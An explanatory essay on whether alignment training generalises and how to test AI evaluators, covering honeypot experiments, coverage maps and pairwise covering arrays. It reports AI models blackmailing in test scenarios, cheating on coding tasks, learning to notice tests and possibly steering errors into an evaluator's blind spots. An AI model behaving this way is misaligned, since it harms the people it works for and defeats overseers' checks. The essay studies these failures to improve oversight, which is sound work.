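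This is evidence against relying on a list of failures with many examples of each. A developer who listed blackmail and sabotage, and collected thousands of transcripts of Claude avoiding both, would have gained only 7 points. Direct training can also hide a wider problem. After training on synthetic honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on the honeypots.

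The advice prompts don't account for all of the improvement, however. As a last step in preparing the training replies, Claude rewrote each one while referring to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude (a document describing how it should think and behave). Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the starting rate. The unrewritten replies already came from a model given helpful temporary instructions, which had been enough to reach 3% with the honeypot-like training scenarios. Resemblance to the test may therefore still help when the replies are less polished, although the honeypot set was also about ten times as large.

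The advice set also partly resembles the test, because its users can achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or getting around oversight, which is much the same temptation that Claude faces in the honeypots. The format, the topics and Claude's role differ, but the failure mode is mostly the same, so the result shows transfer across settings more clearly than transfer across failure modes. The team still used a list, which they made by asking Claude for principles relevant to the behaviour that worried them, then for types of prompt under each principle, and then for scenarios.

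Some evidence suggests wider transfer. The model trained on advice did best on the overall "misaligned behaviour" score of an older automated assessment, which covers more than the honeypots. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither targeted blackmail.

OpenAI found broader transfer with a different method. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations written to train 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 subject areas. On 44 of 53 independent evaluations, the resulting model beat a baseline trained with the same amount of computation. Thirty of the improvements were significant, as were three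 declines.

With the 5% limited to health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The health data thus reduced a different kind of failure in coding, which is more than the advice set showed. The comparison doesn't show that the other subjects were useless, because the 53 evaluations and the 19 are different sets.

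### Would reasons help an evaluator?

One result in *Teaching Claude Why* does involve an evaluator directly. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing the honeypot transcripts by their preference model's score (a preference model is a kind of reward model). This worked even worse than keeping every transcript in which Claude declined. They believe that the preference model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in this setting. They give no figure, but the example shows how a gap in one model's training can pass to another, since an evaluator that misjudges a setting also chooses poor training data for it.

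The language-model judge has a different limitation, which is that it checked only whether Claude declined. It apparently did that job, but the transcripts it kept were still not much use, because a label that records one failure doesn't show whether a refusal was reluctant or well reasoned.

For an evaluator, the equivalent of a reason is an explanation of why an output is wrong. A developer could train one evaluator on verdicts alone and another on the same verdicts with explanations, then compare them using MOOD's all-but-one test, which uses a kind of failure left out of their training. If explanations teach a general standard, the evaluator trained on them should catch more of these failures.

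That experiment would need a third evaluator trained with irrelevant text in place of the explanations. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) show the need for this control. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, then measured how often it boxed answers to other questions.

| Added to each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
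|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| A neutral sentence about a set of problems | 62.5% |

Stating the policy worked best, but a sentence that never mentioned boxes produced most of the gain, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Results with other filler sentences ranged from 21.5% to 62.5%. In their tests of richer behaviours, explanations written by a stronger model strengthened the behaviour but hurt the student's performance on science questions more than the student's own explanations did.

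Even with good explanations, an evaluator may gain less from training than Claude did. Claude could probably already recognise blackmail as wrong, so training only had to change how it acted. An evaluator that notices a violation but scores it as trivial, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Apollo Research's test, has a similar problem. But an evaluator that can't see why a lemma is false or a program is insecure lacks a skill, and a principle such as "check every step" doesn't teach that skill.

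### A map of situations and failure rates

Yoav Hollander, chief technology officer of Foretellix, which makes software for testing autonomous vehicles, replied to Anthropic's work in *Coverage-driven alignment* (Hollander, 2026). He agrees that principles matter but thinks developers also need a systematic record of where training has worked. He proposes coverage-driven verification, which car developers use to test driving systems across combinations of weather, road type and other drivers' behaviour. In a later post, *When is misalignment just a bug*, he says he is one of the method's originators and notes that it became standard in chip design.

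The unit of the map is a bucket, a combination of values on one or more dimensions. Hollander's suggested dimensions include the type of temptation, the AI's role, the severity of the situation and the constitutional principle at stake. Each bucket fixes the values of perhaps two dimensions and leaves the others random. His illustration has three buckets, where coverage is the number of tests run as a share of the number planned:

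| Temptation | Role | Coverage | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | Assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
| Reputation | Researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

The first bucket has the lowest failure rate but the least evidence. If the plan was 1,000 tests per bucket, 0.5% is about one failure in 230 tests, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.4%. The second bucket's 1.1% would come from 11 failures in 1,000. The chief executive could therefore be safer or more dangerous than the assistant, and the developer should run more tests before deciding.

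Developers train on a few examples from every bucket, test the model, and assign each failure to its bucket. When they find a failure, they vary its details to learn how far the problem extends. They then train on the whole problem area, since fixing only the one case might leave similar cases failing. Suppose a simulated chief executive secretly agrees on prices with a competitor. If the map already has a bucket for price fixing, the developers need more or better training examples there. Otherwise, they first have to add one.

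Developers also revise the map as results come in. They may split "profit" into short-term and long-term profit, test a troublesome bucket more often, or add a dimension such as cooperation between several AIs.

A coverage map for an evaluator can include the failure mode as a dimension, because the test begins with a finished output and the developer can choose what is wrong with it, either by injecting an error or by sorting outputs by their natural errors. A tester of Claude can choose only the situation, since Claude fails after the test begins. In the evaluator's map, the failure column would show the share of flawed outputs missed, and another column would show false alarms on sound outputs of the same kind. Mohammadi's and Ghafouri's tables by injected error are one-dimensional versions of such a map.

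### Covering every pair with 16 tests

Covering every combination quickly becomes impractical. If a developer classifies flawed outputs by topic, failure mode, position of the error, the model that wrote the output, and severity, with four values for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values from different dimensions appear together in at least one test. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five dimensions, and each choice gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 160 pairs. Each test has one value on every dimension and so contains 10 pairs. Sixteen tests therefore contain 160 pairs, which is exactly enough if no pair occurs twice.

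In the table below, each row is a topic and each column is a failure mode. The three numbers in each cell are the position, the model and the severity, in that order.

| Topic | Failure 1 | Failure 2 | Failure 3 | Failure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 1 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 |

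For example, an error in position 4 with severity 1 occurs only in the second row, under failure 3. Testers call any table that includes every pair a covering array, and NIST, the US standards institute, extends the definition to every combination of t values. When each combination occurs equally often, the table is an orthogonal array. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, gives the number of repetitions as

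λ = N / vᵗ,

for N tests and v values per dimension. Here λ = 16/4² = 1, so the table has no waste, and fewer than 16 tests could not cover even the pairs of topic and failure mode.

Sixteen examples are far too few to train an evaluator, but a developer could produce 1,000 examples of each combination in the table. Every failure mode would then make up a quarter of the data and occur equally often with every topic, position, source model and severity, so the evaluator couldn't predict the failure mode from the source model. ProofVerifier's data lacked this balance between sources and methods, which made its ablation harder to interpret. The developer would also need sound outputs with the same mix of topics and source models, so that the evaluator couldn't use those features to predict the verdict.

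### When pairs are not enough

The 16 tests cover all the pairs but only a quarter of the combinations of three values. Pairwise testing assumes that most failures involve only a few interacting factors, as *TestifAI* (2026) states in a summary of these methods for deep learning. For ordinary software, *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) reports that one or two parameters cause most failures and that no known failure had needed more than six. Even so, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei found that pairwise tests were worse than the same number of random tests at detecting deadlocks in a network simulator.

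A large test on neural networks is less encouraging. Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, asked models questions about images after degrading the image, the wording of the question, or both. They used five kinds of damage for each, at four strengths, which makes 400 combinations of image and text damage. In one case, the model still answered correctly when the photograph was slightly blurred or when the question had a few wrong characters, but the two together changed its answer from "black" to "brown".

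Two of the models were versions of Qwen. Among questions that these models answered correctly under every single kind of damage, 26% to 29% failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. The share of these vulnerable questions that 25 tests could find depended on how Wan and Wang chose the tests:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found |
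|---|---|
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53–57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that had failed most in earlier results | about 80% |

Pairwise coverage did worst here. Many of the failures probably depend on a particular combination of four factors, which are the kind and strength of damage to the image and the kind and strength of damage to the question. The "black" to "brown" question failed under only four of the 400 combinations, so 25 random tests would have a 23% chance of including at least one of them.

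The guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the factors. Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of each type of damage as separate factors, so 25 tests covered every pair. If the tester instead counts each damaged image and each damaged question as one value, there are two factors with 20 values each, and pairwise coverage takes 400 tests. Readers therefore learn very little from a developer's report of "100% pairwise coverage" of an evaluator's failures unless the developer also lists the factors.

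The best method used earlier failures to decide where to look, much as Hollander recommends. It learned from other models' results on different images, so an evaluator's developer might start with the combinations that earlier evaluators missed. A developer with no earlier results could use a covering array for the first round, then plan later rounds based on the failures.

### Relevant and irrelevant dimensions

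Choosing the dimensions is harder than covering them. *Broadening the training set for alignment* (Herd), written before Anthropic's results, distinguishes dimensions that affect the right answer from those that don't. Seth Herd draws on his experience with a research group that trained networks to recognise objects such as forks. The number of tines affects whether something is a fork, but the lighting and surface pattern don't. A network trained on forks with three to five tines may fail on one with two or six, even if it has seen every angle and material.

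Herd wants training to include both relevant and irrelevant changes. For an AI model, a relevant change is a new kind of decision, such as whether to help a user copy the model's weights out of the developer's control when the user has a persuasive argument. An irrelevant change alters the length, details or context of a decision while the right choice stays the same. Kutasov and colleagues' unused tools were an irrelevant change, and their results suggest that such changes can help.

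Failure modes are the obvious relevant dimension for an evaluator. Topic, style and source model should be irrelevant to the verdict, though topic can matter if the evaluator needs specialist knowledge to see the error. To vary both kinds of dimension, the developer needs some examples that repeat the same flaw across different subjects and wordings, and others that change or remove the flaw while keeping the subject and wording the same.

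One reader of Herd's post doubted that anyone knows how to identify the relevant dimensions of text, and Herd agreed that nobody does. A model trained to be honest might learn to be honest only when someone can check, because the training examples fit both rules. Similarly, an evaluator could learn to detect an apologetic tone instead of falsehood if every false report in its training data has that tone.

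The same reader worried that widening the training set even slightly would spread the examples impossibly thin. This is true of full combinations, which specify a value for every dimension. With 50,000 examples and five random dimensions of four values, each full combination gets about 49 examples. With ten dimensions, there are over a million combinations, and most get none. But each pair of values from two different dimensions gets about 3,125 examples whether there are five dimensions or ten. The objection is serious only if the evaluator has to learn from rare combinations of many values, and the failures Wan and Wang describe suggest that it sometimes does.

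Another objection was that a process that can produce good decisions in new situations could simply make the decisions itself. Herd answered that training builds the result into the model's weights, so the whole process doesn't have to run each time. The same answer works for evaluators, since a judge that is too slow and expensive to read every conversation may still be practical for labelling 50,000 examples.

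The most worrying objection was that Anthropic had apparently already tried Herd's idea with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made the model better at noticing tests. Herd conceded that the attempt seemed to have backfired, but suggested that more varied contexts might help. Evaluators can learn similar cues even if they can't detect tests. Fomin's detectors, for example, learned to recognise the datasets their examples came from. A coverage map with 1,000 buckets would be little help if one language model wrote all the flawed examples in the same recognisable style.

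### What the map leaves out

Hollander acknowledges that developers won't know the right dimensions in advance. They may discover some by studying accidents or legal cases, but he considers the growing number of possible dimensions perhaps the hardest problem. An AI chief executive could run many kinds of business with many strategies, and each might need its own map. Coverage is also limited by the quality of the checks used to decide whether a run has failed.

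He expects the method to help less against an adversary, because the average failure rate is a poor guide when someone can choose the worst case. If an evaluator misses every flaw in one of 200 equally common buckets and catches everything else, its average miss rate is only 0.5%. But a language model trained against that evaluator could learn to put its errors in that bucket, and the miss rate could approach 100%. Developers of reward models should therefore pay more attention to the worst buckets than to the average.

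A commenter on Hollander's post objected that coverage is largely unnecessary if developers rely on good character, since chief executives don't become more ethical with experience. Hollander replied that a developer still has to find out where the character training worked. He added that "be of good character" leaves more situations unmentioned than a detailed rulebook does, which makes searching for gaps more necessary. Anthropic's results fit this view fairly well. Principles produced much of the improvement, but tests in new situations were needed to show that the wider problem remained despite Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate.

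Those results also complicate Hollander's proposal to use the same map for training and testing, with fresh random examples so that the model can't memorise the answers. Fresh examples from a bucket the model was trained on show only that it has learned that bucket. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in other scenarios. A developer using a map for an evaluator should therefore keep some whole failure modes out of training, and use the evaluator's recall on those to estimate how it will handle failures that aren't on the map.
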